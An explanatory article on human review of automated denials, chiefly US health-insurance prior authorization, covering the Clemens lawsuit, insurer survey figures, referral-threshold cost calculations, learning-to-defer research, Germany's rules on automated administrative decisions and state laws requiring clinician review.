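# Human review of automated decisions: who reviews denials, how appeals work and how experts oversee the systems

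## What an automated denial is and where people enter the process

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, from data about the case. It is a denial when it refuses, reduces or ends something the person asked for or was already receiving. Lenders use such software on loan applications, public agencies on benefit claims, online platforms on posts and accounts, and health insurers on requests for treatment. Many laws require a qualified person to take responsibility for a refusal, and many give the person refused a way to challenge it. US health insurance has the most extensive rules and public data, and patients there have also sued over whether anyone qualified looked at their cases.

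### One denial, from request to appeal

In December 2023 Carol Clemens entered a skilled nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private health plan that provides Medicare benefits under contract with the US government. Her doctor prescribed a stay until at least January 18. On December 28, ten days after she arrived, the insurer told her it would stop paying. At that point she could not eat solid food, walk without help or speak more than a few words at a time. She appealed immediately, and a day later the insurer refused again, saying a longer stay was "not medically necessary". She went home on January 3, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. She spent more than two weeks in hospital, then started her rehabilitation again.

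Ziegler's 2026 note in the Columbia Law Review, *AI-Generated Denials*, takes this account from the complaint in a class action against UnitedHealth Group, so it is one side's version. The plaintiffs also allege that the company used artificial intelligence in place of medical professionals. Clemens's condition, however bad, cannot prove this allegation, because a human reviewer could have made the same decision.

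Her doctor's prescription was the request, and the notice of December 28 was the denial. The insurer's reconsideration was the first appeal, which is decided within the organization that issued the denial. Independent review normally comes next, when a person or body outside the insurer can reverse the result. Ziegler's account mentions no such review between the refused appeal and the lawsuit. According to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing by the Kansas legislature's research staff, the federal court let part of the suit proceed in February 2025. Because of the potential for irreparable harm, it did not require the plaintiffs to finish Medicare's appeals process first. Clemens returned home six days after the denial, so an outside reviewer who ruled for her in February could have made the insurer pay but would have been too late to prevent her fall.

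### What the insurer is judging

Prior authorization is a health plan's approval of a service before the patient receives it. The clinician's office sends clinical and administrative information to the plan, which approves all or part of the request, asks for more documents or refuses. A plan that grants ten of thirty requested days has also issued a denial. Plans also check care while the patient is receiving it (concurrent review, as happened to Clemens) and after it has ended (retrospective review). Claims review usually means deciding, after treatment, whether and how much to pay. Reviews of medical necessity at any of these times are often called utilization review, though KFF, a health policy research organization, cautions in its brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that state and federal definitions differ.

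Medical necessity is the standard a plan uses to decide whether care is appropriate for a particular patient and therefore covered. In Medicare it comes from a 1965 statute that bars payment for services not "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". Ziegler explains that neither Congress nor the health department has added a binding definition, and critics complain that the results are inconsistent. The argument for a loose standard is that patients differ and medicine changes. Private insurers have moved towards more precise rules, but Ziegler cites scholars who found that those rules reduced access to care for people whose circumstances did not fit them. This is a problem for automation, because fixed criteria are the easiest to program.

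Insurers and doctors both have financial incentives that make their judgments harder to trust. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a set payment for each enrollee and keeps what it does not spend on care, while a doctor who charges by the service earns more by ordering more services.

Many denials are not based on medical grounds, or at least not openly. In an administrative denial, the plan refuses a request because it excludes the service, the provider is outside its network or the request is incomplete. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress from MACPAC, the commission that advises it on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, separates these from refusals for failing the plan's medical-necessity criteria. Most state laws on AI in utilization review cover only medical denials, as does the pledge many insurers made in 2025 to have medical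 professionals review denials that involve clinical issues.

In practice, administrative denials and medical necessity denials overlap. A plan may refuse a scan because "information is missing", when the missing information is the doctor's evidence that the patient needs the scan. Ziegler points out that such a denial is about medical necessity. If the plan files it as administrative, a clinician may never see it.

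### What each kind of software contributes

Fixed rules are the oldest tool. Someone writes them as a chain of if-then statements, such as "if a patient has a certain diagnosis, then a certain test is allowed." The software compares the request with these criteria and reports whether it meets them. Anyone who can read the rule can check the answer, but the rule cannot account for a patient's situation that its writer did not foresee.

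Developers fit a predictive model to past cases, and it estimates what will happen in a new one, such as whether the plan is likely to cover a treatment or how many days a patient with Clemens's diagnosis and age would usually stay in a facility. The estimate is based on similar patients, and Clemens could be an exception. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that a model trained on an insurer's past denials can treat the wrongful ones as correct. They add that medical records often leave out what support a patient has outside the clinic, which is a serious gap when the decision is whether to send someone home.

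A language model can condense a long medical file into a summary for the reviewer, then draft a recommendation and a letter that gives the patient a reason. Providers also use language models to write their requests. MACPAC cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery to ten minutes, from between one and two hours. These models typically err by inventing details or leaving them out. A reviewer can catch an invented detail by looking for it in the file, but cannot notice an omission by reading only the summary.

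An insurer can also combine these tools. A request might fail a fixed rule, receive a forecast that the patient will recover soon, and reach the reviewer with a summary and a refusal already drafted.

### Software that decides and software that recommends

According to public information that MACPAC reviewed, most health plans let software approve a request or refer it to a person, and leave denials to people. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed described their own tools the same way. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". It can make approval very fast, with an industry-reported median of 29 seconds in some cases.

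The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of US state insurance regulators, used a finer scale when it surveyed health insurers. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* distinguishes three levels: in automation, no person intervenes; in augmentation, the model suggests an answer and a person decides; and in support, the model supplies information without suggesting a decision.

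These categories describe how a process looks on paper. Suppose software recommends denial in 1,000 cases and a doctor confirms 990 of them. If the doctor signed without examining the files, the software largely determined the outcomes, and the denials were effectively automated even though a person signed each one. But the 99% agreement rate alone cannot show whether the doctor examined them, because a careful doctor would also have confirmed 990 recommendations if those 990 were correct. The review should be judged by how many of the wrong recommendations the doctor caught. To catch them, a reviewer needs the file, enough time and the authority to disagree.

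Mello and colleagues call the weak version of this arrangement a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They worry that a machine-written summary gives the reviewer an idea of the right answer before the review starts, and that insurers press reviewers to follow the software. They do not measure how often either happens. They argue that a medical professional should assess the harder requests without an AI tool first summarizing the file and recommending a denial. That would rule out some of what the NAIC classes as mere support.

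Older software can also deny claims without any human review. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without reviewing each one for medical necessity. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the affected patients.

### How many insurers use these tools

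In the NAIC survey, 78 of 93 companies used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance operations, which is the 84% that most writers quote. Another eight planned to or were exploring it. Sixteen states sent out the survey in October 2024, with answers due in January 2025. A company had to respond if it sold insurance in one of those states and had earned more than $250 million in premiums nationally in 2023, or if it held a significant share of one of the markets surveyed.

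The headline figure also covers marketing and fraud detection, so it is a poor guide to denials. The answers on prior authorization are more useful, and the table gives them for the 76 companies that sell individual major medical policies.

| Use of AI or machine learning in prior authorization | Use, plan to use or are exploring | In production |
|---|---:|---:|
| Determine whether a service needs authorization | 26 | 7 |
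| Review requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Review requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Other prior authorization tasks | 20 | 9 |

The executive summary of the NAIC report states, based on the third row, that 12% of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations. That figure is nine of 76 companies, but the nine include companies that were only planning or exploring such use. Four, or about 5%, had a tool in production, and their answers don't show whether a person made the final decision. The other counts are also rough. Elsewhere in the report, only 18 companies list prior authorization as an area where AI is in production, fewer than the 29 in the table.

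The survey's definition of AI leaves out scorecards and tables that map a characteristic to a decision in a fixed way, so an insurer that refused requests by fixed rules alone could truthfully report that it used no AI. The definition does include generalized linear models, a family of statistical regressions that insurers used long before the current interest in AI. The survey covered individual, employer and student policies for which the insurer bears the risk. It did not cover Medicare Advantage, the setting of Clemens's case, or self-funded employer plans, which KFF says cover most workers with insurance through their jobs.

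Of 84 insurers, 54 answered that none of their algorithms ran without human intervention. Another 21 said 5% did, and two said 75% did. These answers are consistent with the industry's position that people issue the denials, but they do not test it. Companies classified their own systems, and their answers covered every business function. They also counted algorithms rather than requests, so an algorithm that handles a million requests counts the same as one that handles a hundred.

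### Where people can act

People can change the outcome by setting the rules, deciding the case, hearing the appeal or auditing the results. Those who set the rules choose which services need approval, write the criteria and decide when software may approve a request without human review. Their choices affect every patient in the plan. A clinician who relaxed the criteria so that patients could keep nursing care longer would help people who never learn that a rule applied to them.

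The reviewer who examines a request before the plan refuses it decides the case. A qualified reviewer has the training, information and authority to reach a different result from the system. Federal rules and a growing number of state laws require a clinician to do this review for many medical denials. If a patient appeals, other people review the decision, first inside the insurer and then outside it. Mello and colleagues note that few patients appeal.

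Auditors look at many finished cases together, so they can find patterns that no single reviewer would notice, such as a model that keeps ending stays too early for patients who live alone. They can find these patterns even among patients who never appealed. But *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), reported on behalf of the state regulators, found that 25 of 84 insurers do not audit their AI models. In Medicaid, states must hire outside organizations to review their managed care plans, but MACPAC found that federal guidance does not require those organizations to check whether denials were clinically appropriate.

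The disagreement over whether a person is still needed is largely about which of these jobs to keep. MACPAC wants someone with appropriate expertise to review and authorize every medical-necessity denial, including those that software proposes. A second option is to let software issue denials and have a person review them on appeal, which saves expert time but relies on patients to notice errors and contest them. A third is to have experts audit the system instead of reviewing individual cases, on the view that they do more good by correcting a faulty rule than by catching its mistakes one at a time. The most radical position is that sufficiently accurate software needs no human reviewer.

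## How a system decides which cases go to a person

When software is allowed to approve requests but must leave denials to people, the rules that sort the requests determine which patients' cases a qualified person considers. Lenders and public agencies also have to decide which cases experts should review, which is difficult because expert time is limited and the cases that need it are not always obvious.

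### From request to referral

Designs differ, but a typical system has four steps. The software first checks that the request includes the patient's plan number, the diagnosis and procedure codes and the clinical notes, and returns it to the doctor's office if anything is missing. A request that stays incomplete can end in an administrative denial.

The software then compares a complete request with the plan's criteria. A rule for a scan of the lower back might require six weeks of physiotherapy first. The software may be able to confirm this from billing codes, or a language model may have to search the notes for it. The system then marks each criterion as met, unmet or unclear.

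In the third step, a predictive model gives the request a score, such as the chance that a reviewer would approve it. Simpler systems skip the score and rely on the criteria alone. Finally, the software compares the score with the referral threshold, the level of uncertainty or risk at which a system sends a case to a person. Suppose the plan automatically approves requests that score 95% or more. A request that scores 97% is approved within seconds, while one that scores 90% goes to a reviewer. If the scores are accurate, nine in ten requests that score 90% still deserve approval, so a reviewer who treats referral as a sign of a bad request will refuse too many.

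### Why software may approve but a person must refuse

Some laws now require this one-sided arrangement. In Iowa, software may do the first review of a prior authorization request, but it may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading one on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make the denial, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The limit on delays matters because a system that never denies a request can still leave a patient waiting.

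The main argument for the asymmetry is that a wrong denial harms one person, who may be ill and probably will not appeal, while a wrong approval is paid for first by the insurer, which can spread the cost over all its members.

A second argument is that software can miss circumstances relevant to a case. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, makes this argument about public benefits in *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung* (2025). An applicant who meets the legal conditions usually has a right to the benefit, so once a computer has confirmed the conditions, there is nothing left to decide. If the computer finds a condition unmet, the applicant may be ineligible or the program may have missed a relevant circumstance, and an official can check which. Automation also gives officials more time for this work. *Germany* (2026), an article on the country's administrative procedure,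 describes civil servants who can concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgment and empathy.

Automatic approval lets some wrong approvals through. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of automatic approvals are wrong, that a reviewer would catch 70% of those, and that a review costs $60. For a $1,500 scan, review would save an average of $21 per request, which is less than the review costs, so the plan does better to accept the errors. For a $20,000 operation, it would save $280, so the plan should have someone review the request. An unnecessary operation can also injure the patient. A plan therefore has good reason to limit automatic approval to services that are cheap and safe.

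Wrong approvals are also hard to detect. A patient who receives a treatment has no reason to complain about the approval, and clinics may learn which phrases get a request approved. The plan will find these errors only if it checks a sample of the requests its software approved.

### What makes a case complex

A case is poorly suited to software alone if the standard leaves room for discretion, the evidence conflicts, or the important facts are in free text instead of coded fields. The same is true if past cases are a poor guide because the person's circumstances are rare, or if an error would have severe consequences.

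The table applies these criteria to two requests. One is a renewal of glucose sensors for a patient with type 1 diabetes who has used them for two years. The other is Carol Clemens's stay in a nursing facility, which her insurer ended three weeks before the date her doctor had prescribed.

| Criterion | Glucose sensors | Nursing facility stay |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The plan's rule lists a diagnosis and a treatment | Someone must judge how much recovery is enough to go home |
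| Conflicting evidence | Prescription and pharmacy records agree | The doctor wants three more weeks; a forecast from similar patients might suggest fewer |
| Unstructured records | Codes answer every question | Notes describe how she walks, eats and speaks |
| Rare circumstances | Many patients have the same profile | Few past patients may share her mix of problems |
| Severe consequences | Approval carries little risk, but refusal could be dangerous | She could fall at home |

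The sensor request is easy on the first four criteria. The fifth depends on whether the request is approved or refused. Approving the sensors is almost harmless, but refusing them could leave the patient without warning of a dangerous drop in blood sugar. Software can therefore safely approve this request, but a person should examine any refusal. Clemens's request is hard on nearly every row, and a plan that sorted cases this way would have sent it to a clinician.

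The first four criteria identify cases where an error is more likely, and the last identifies cases where an error would have more serious consequences. A difficult case may not be worth a specialist's time if little depends on it. File length is a poor substitute for any of these criteria, since a case with a 400-page file is easy if every page supports the same conclusion.

### Germany's rule on discretion

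German administrative law makes the first criterion a legal limit. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, reproduced on the legal website LexMea) has been in force since January 2017. It lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose the outcome. For example, an office that "may" close an unsafe restaurant could order repairs instead. An authority has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it to judge whether a condition holds, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

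The permission can cover a single type of decision. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, published on Bavaria's official legal database, Gesetze Bayern, lets public broadcasters issue licence-fee notices automatically, again only where no discretion exists. Without such a provision, an official must issue even a routine certificate. According to a proposal published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the aviation office could not automatically issue drone pilots' certificates of competence because the air traffic regulations did not yet allow it. Bitkom complains that such provisions are very rare in practice.

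Unlike the American laws, Section 35a treats approvals and refusals alike. An authority with permission can use a computer to refuse a request when the rule is fixed, but not to grant a discretionary benefit. If US states applied a similar rule to medical necessity, software might have to stop approving many of the requests it now clears in seconds.

German tax and social law sort cases more finely. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that authorities in these fields may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A tax office can then process one return by computer and give another to an official. This works more like a referral threshold, though someone has to define what counts as a reason.

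A ban on automating discretion is easy to apply, but it sends officials simple cases in which they always use their discretion the same way. It also lets the system decide cases without human review when the rule is fixed but the facts are unusual. A legislative text from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, addresses the second problem. It adds section 35a to state law, along with a duty to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss.

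Some lawyers would drop the ban. A legal study published by Duncker & Humblot argues that authorities may in principle automate discretionary decisions, except where the special circumstances of a case might need consideration. An Austrian ministry takes a similar view in a draft law. According to the explanatory notes, the Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, discretion does not by itself rule out automation, because an authority can decide in advance how it will use it. The highest authority in each field would list the suitable matters after considering how complex the facts and legal questions are and what the technology can do. People could object at the start and have an official decide, or challenge an automated decision afterwards, which would cancel it and bring in an official.

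Germany may move in this direction. In the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, the federal government and the states agreed in December 2025 to reverse the default by the end of 2027, so that the law would permit automation unless a statute forbids it. The agenda's sentence on section 35a does not specify whether discretionary decisions would still need a person. Bitkom proposes removing the exclusion and adopting the test from tax law, but would keep officials in charge of complex individual judgments, especially on sanctions and public safety.

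The same reform program would extend "deemed approval", a much older rule under which a permit counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline. The Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) schedules a bill on this for the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. Here too, an application can be approved, but not denied, without anyone having examined it.

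### When a review is worth its cost

Where the law leaves the choice open, an organization can derive a referral threshold from the costs. Take a denial that the software proposes. Let p be the chance that it is wrong, d the share of wrong denials a reviewer catches, C the harm of a wrong denial and R the cost of a review. Without review, the expected harm is p × C. A reviewer prevents the share d of it, so the review is worth p × d × C. The organization should refer the case when

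p × d × C > R, which is the same as p > R ÷ (d × C).

As an illustration, if a wrong denial does $8,000 of harm and reviewers catch 70% of wrong denials, reviewing a wrong denial prevents $5,600 of harm on average. If a review costs $60, it is worth doing when the chance that the denial is wrong is above 60 ÷ 5,600, or about 1.1%. The organization should send a proposed denial to a person even when the software is 98% likely to be right, because the 2% chance of error is above that threshold.

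This calculation counts the harm to the patient. If the organization counts only its own costs, and 10% of wrong denials lead to an appeal that costs it $300 to handle, the expected cost of a wrong denial falls from $8,000 to $30. Even if every proposed denial were wrong, a $60 review would save the organization only 0.7 × $30 = $21. A perfect reviewer would save it $30, which is still less than the cost of the review.

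Both calculations assume the same patients, software and reviewers, so better technology would not remove the difference. A legal duty to review would remove it, and so would making the organization liable for the harm. More appeals would have a limited effect. Even if every proposed denial were wrong, patients in this example would have to appeal more than 29% of them before review saved the organization as much as it cost. A contractor that earns a share of the spending it prevents, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, has even less reason to review denials.

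The formula also refers fewer cases to reviewers when they catch fewer errors. If they catch only 20% of wrong denials, the threshold rises to 3.75%. An organization that gave its reviewers too little time could then use their poor results to justify referring fewer cases. Since d depends partly on how the organization sets up the work, it should find out why d is low before raising the threshold.

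Reviewers also sometimes overturn correct denials. If they turn 2% of correct denials into wrong approvals that cost $3,000 each, the expected cost of reviewing a correct denial rises by $60, and the threshold roughly doubles, to 2.1%. This is still low enough to send many proposed denials to a person.

Where a person must review every medical denial, a health plan can use the same reasoning to decide how thorough each review should be. If a specialist costs $240 more than a general reviewer and catches 70% of wrong denials instead of 40%, the extra expense is worthwhile when p, the chance that the denial is wrong, exceeds 10%. The plan could send denials above that threshold to the specialist and the rest, which would be most of them, to the general reviewer.

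### Models that learn when to defer

The formula uses one value of d for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. Machine-learning methods called "learning to defer" are designed to account for this. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes these systems as either making a prediction or delegating the decision to a human expert. An ordinary threshold is based on the software's uncertainty, while a system that learns to defer also estimates how well the person would do on the same case. It refers the case when the expected improvement is worth the cost.

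Suppose the software is right 60% of the time about a drug for a rare disease, and a general reviewer is right 55% of the time. An ordinary confidence threshold would refer the case because the software's confidence is low, but the reviewer would be less likely to decide it correctly. If a specialist is right 85% of the time, the case should go to the specialist. On a routine scan, the software might be right 90% of the time and the general reviewer 97%, so referral could be worthwhile even though the software's confidence is high.

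Developers can train the predictive model and the referral rule together, or keep an existing model unchanged and train only the rule. The second approach would suit an insurer that bought its model from a vendor. Both approaches normally need past cases that include the reviewer's answer and the correct one. For insurance denials, the correct answer is often missing because most patients do not appeal and nobody rechecks the result. A system trained only on reviewers' decisions would learn to predict what reviewers do, including their mistakes.

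Recent work no longer assumes that a reviewer is always available and always equally good. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, experts have limited capacity, so the cost of a referral (R in the formula) depends on how busy they are. It rises when one more referral would make an urgent case wait, instead of staying fixed at $60.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also lets d change. Its simulated reviewers improve as they warm up, then get worse as they tire. The system tracks how much work each reviewer has done and accounts for how each referral affects later ones, so it may avoid referring an easy case to keep the reviewer fresh for a hard one. The performance curves draw on psychological research, but because the reviewers are simulated, the results don't establish how much a real insurer would gain. A reviewer's skill may also change over longer periods,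 which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

### Where routing breaks

All these methods depend on the software's estimate of how likely each denial is to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that about 1% of the denials it rates as 1% likely to be wrong really are wrong. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still underestimate the errors in one group. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 proposed denials an estimate of 0.5%, and 50 of them are wrong, as predicted. If 20 of those errors fall among 500 patients who live alone, the error rate in that group is 4%, far above the 1.1% threshold. None of those patients would get a review, because the model's estimate for each of them is still 0.5%.

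A score that seems reasonable can still put cases in the wrong order for review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a program that looks for rejections caused by traits such as sex, race or age. It scores a candidate, replaces those traits with the values of the favored group, and scores the candidate again. If the outcome changes, the case goes on a list for human review, with the largest changes in score at the top. In tests, reviewing 5% of decisions from this list found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

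An earlier version ranked candidates by how much of their score came from protected traits, and it did worse than chance. It ignored how close each candidate was to the cutoff, where even a small bias can change the result. Barach used public data on incomes and criminal risk instead of real hiring records, and defined a harmed candidate by the same rescoring that produces the list. The 55% therefore covers only one kind of error, and would not include a candidate whom the software rejected because it misread a diploma.

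Complex cases that look simple are harder to catch. Two patients may have the same age, diagnosis and length of stay, but one goes home to a daughter and the other to an empty flat up three flights of stairs. If the form has no field for this, both get the same high-confidence score. Lowering the threshold a little would not separate them, because the software has no data on how they differ. The doctor knows the difference, so the form could include a question about whether anything in the case is unusual, and the system could send every "yes" to a reviewer. Clinics might tick the box too often if it helped their requests, or never if it only slowed them down. The Austrian draft's right to object avoids some of this, because the affected person can ask for an official without proving that the case is special.

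Finally, an organization may set its threshold by how many cases its staff can review. Suppose 1,000 proposed denials a day exceed the 1.1% threshold, and the reviewers have time for 400. Management can raise the threshold until only 400 remain, which leaves 600 people without a review that would have been worth more than it cost. Or it can send all 1,000 to the reviewers and give them less time for each, in which case they will probably catch fewer errors. On the figures above, it should hire more reviewers, but an organization that counts only its own appeal costs would see no reason to. Where only a person may issue a denial, a shortage of reviewers leads to longer waits or to pressure on the plan to let its software approve more cases.

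## Who may issue a health insurance denial

When a health plan's software proposes a denial, someone with the legal authority to issue it still has to do so. In the United States, the type of coverage determines who that can be. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans and the health benefits of private employers, and state laws add requirements for the policies that insurers sell to individuals and employers. Some rules require a clinician only to review the plan's decision before it goes out, while others require the clinician to make the decision.

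### Medicare Advantage

If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse any part of a request on grounds of medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer must know Medicare's coverage criteria and hold a current, unrestricted license from any state. Section 422.566(d) of the federal health regulations requires this review whether a person or a program proposed the refusal.

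The requirement for reviewers' expertise has become stricter. The copy of the regulation on FindLaw, a legal reference site, requires "sufficient medical and other expertise", which almost any doctor could claim to have. After complaints that plan clinicians without the relevant expertise were issuing denials, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2023), which runs Medicare, moved to require expertise in the field of medicine that is "appropriate for the services at issue". The parallel rule for plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid already has this wording in CustomsMobile's *Requirements Applicable to Certain Integrated Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans*, an unofficial copy from 2025. That rule does not always require the reviewer to share the treating doctor's specialty. A general internist could probably review a routine heart scan, but a plan would find it much harder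 to defend the same internist's refusal of a heart transplant.

Section 422.101(c) requires the plan to apply Medicare's coverage criteria when making its decision and to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The plan's medical director has to take part only "where appropriate". These requirements are from the July 2026 text of *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

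CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, explains how coverage rules apply to software. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must reassess the patient before sending a termination notice, and it can stop paying on medical grounds only if the patient no longer needs that level of care. A plan also may not rely on software alone to deny a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay. Because a plan must publish any criteria of its own, a model may not change them as it learns or add unpublished ones.

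The memo's example closely resembles Carol Clemens's case. The 2023 rule applied to coverage from January 1, 2024. Her insurer issued its denial on December 28, four days earlier, and she was still in the facility when the rule took effect.

### Medicaid and employer plans

Most states pay private companies to run at least part of their Medicaid coverage. Under eCFR's *Coverage and authorization of services*, these companies' contracts must allow only someone with appropriate expertise in the patient's needs to refuse a service request or grant less than the patient asked for.

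The Medicaid rule gives the person more power than the Medicare Advantage rule does, because that person has to make the decision instead of reviewing one the plan has already reached. It also covers any refusal of a service request, including one the plan would call administrative, while the Medicare Advantage rule covers only decisions about medical necessity. But the Medicaid rule does not mention a license, so a home care specialist who is not a doctor could have the right expertise to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needs. The same regulation prohibits paying reviewers in a way that rewards them for denying necessary care.

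KFF notes that the Medicaid regulations do not directly address automation. A rule that a person must make the decision still largely prevents software from issuing a denial alone, but it does much less to stop that person from accepting every denial the software proposes.

Employer plans come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 law that entitles people to a "full and fair review" of a refused claim. KFF reports that no federal guidance or updated regulation yet explains what this requires when a plan uses AI. For the initial decision, eCFR's *Claims procedure* sets deadlines, such as 72 hours for urgent care and normally 15 days for other requests before treatment, and lists what the denial notice must contain, but it does not specify who must make a medical decision. The regulation's duty to consult a suitably trained health professional applies on appeal.

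The notice requirement offers some indirect protection. When a health plan denies care as medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgment behind the denial, applying the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances, or offer to do so free of charge. This was a better check when someone had to understand the case to write the explanation. A language model can now draft one from the file, so a detailed notice is weak evidence that a clinician made the judgment.

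### Four designs in state law

State legislatures have imposed four main requirements, often in combination: AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, a licensed clinician must decide, a clinical peer must take part, and the reviewer must exercise independent judgment. A clinical peer is a health professional with a license or specialty similar to that of the clinician who ordered the care, though exact definitions vary by state.

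| Law | Effective date | Who must act | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | A licensed physician or health professional competent in the clinical issues | Decide whether the care is medically necessary |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional | Make the denial after reviewing the patient's case |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment |
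| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Make the denial, for which AI may not be the sole basis |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer | Take part in the review; AI may not supersede the peer's judgment |

By itself, a ban on AI as the sole basis for a denial is the weakest of the four, because it requires a person to take some part in the denial without specifying their training or how much they must contribute. Iowa therefore combines the ban with a rule about who must make the denial. According to the National Law Review, whether that person must be a qualified reviewer or a clinical peer depends on the requesting provider. The review organization must also give that provider a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, but it does not have to give one to the patient.

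California and Washington require a clinician to make the decision and to consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Washington's insurers must also tell both the patient and the provider the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the clinician who oversaw a denial, so the patient can check whether that clinician specializes in the relevant field. In Iowa, a patient would have to ask her own doctor for this information.

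Georgia's law expressly lets AI "participate in decision-making processes", and it lets a qualified person or review organization conduct the review as long as a clinical peer takes part. The law's strength depends on what taking part means. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), which gives the bill's number as SB 544, describes it as requiring a licensed provider's review and approval, which would amount to a veto. If a peer only has to participate, a plan might argue that it can consult the peer and still deny the request over the peer's objection. Illinois avoids this ambiguity because only a clinical peer may make the denial there.

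Under the Arizona Legislature's *Denial of claims; review of claims*, the medical director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The requirement does not mention AI, and the source could be a predictive model, a nurse or an outside contractor. It therefore also bars a director from signing whatever a contractor recommends without exercising independent judgment, which a law limited to AI would not prevent. Utah uses almost the same words in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

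The Arizona bill added to an older duty. According to *HB 2175*, the Arizona House of Representatives' official summary, a medical director with an active Arizona license already had to sign every direct denial of prior authorization based on medical necessity and explain it in writing. Legislators evidently wanted more than a signature. No one voted against the new requirement when the bill first passed each chamber, and the House approved the final version 53 to 1.

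### The same denial under each design

Suppose a neurologist asks a health plan to cover five days in hospital to monitor a child's seizures. The plan's software drafts a denial that recommends monitoring at home instead. The reviewer is an orthopedic surgeon licensed in the state. The surgeon reads the draft and a machine-written summary, does not open the medical file, and approves the denial after 90 seconds.

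The surgeon in this review lacks the relevant specialty and did not examine the case. To separate these two faults, the table adds a surgeon who studies the whole file and a neurologist who approves the draft as quickly as the first surgeon did. The table applies only the wording of each requirement, and a court might read some of the words differently.

| Requirement | Surgeon, draft only | Surgeon, full file | Neurologist, draft only |
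|---|---|---|---|
| AI may not be the sole basis | Arguable | Met | Arguable |
| A licensed clinician must decide after reviewing the case | Not met | Met in Washington; doubtful in California | Not met |
| A clinical peer must take part | Probably not met | Probably not met | Arguably met |
| The reviewer must exercise independent judgment | Not met | Met | Not met |

The plan would argue that the 90-second approval satisfies the sole-basis rule because a doctor considered the recommendation and agreed. The child's parents would reply that the doctor had no information except what the software supplied. Both readings of the rule are plausible, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to settle the matter.

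Washington's law is harder to satisfy because the surgeon has to review the child's history and circumstances. A plan might claim that the summary covered them, but a summary could omit that the child had stopped breathing during a seizure. But a surgeon who reviewed the file would qualify, because a medical license generally doesn't limit a doctor to one specialty. California also requires the clinician to be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, and an orthopedic surgeon's competence in childhood epilepsy is open to challenge.

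A clinical-peer rule prevents reviews by doctors in the wrong specialty. The surgeon is probably not a peer of the neurologist, however carefully the surgeon reads the case. But a second neurologist who spent 90 seconds on the case could satisfy the rule, unless a court decided that such a brief look did not count as taking part. The independent-judgment rule rules out both 90-second approvals, but it would allow a review by a careful surgeon who did not know enough about epilepsy to notice the software's mistake.

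Iowa's full law would probably disqualify the surgeon, because it sets requirements for the reviewer's qualifications in addition to the sole-basis rule. In a Medicare Advantage plan, the surgeon would have trouble showing expertise appropriate to the service, and the plan would have to show that it based the decision on the child's clinical notes. The initial-decision rules for an employer plan that pays its own claims would not disqualify the surgeon.

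To prevent both failures, a law must require reviewers to have relevant expertise and to examine the case. A regulator can check expertise by comparing the reviewer's credentials with the service requested. To check whether the reviewer examined the case, the regulator needs evidence of how the reviewer worked, and the laws require very little of it.

### No minimum time and no record of the review

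None of the five state laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires a log of which documents the reviewer opened. A fixed minimum would not suit every request, since ten minutes is too long for some and too short for others. But without a record of the review, a plan can appear to meet a duty of independent judgment by having its reviewers tick a box.

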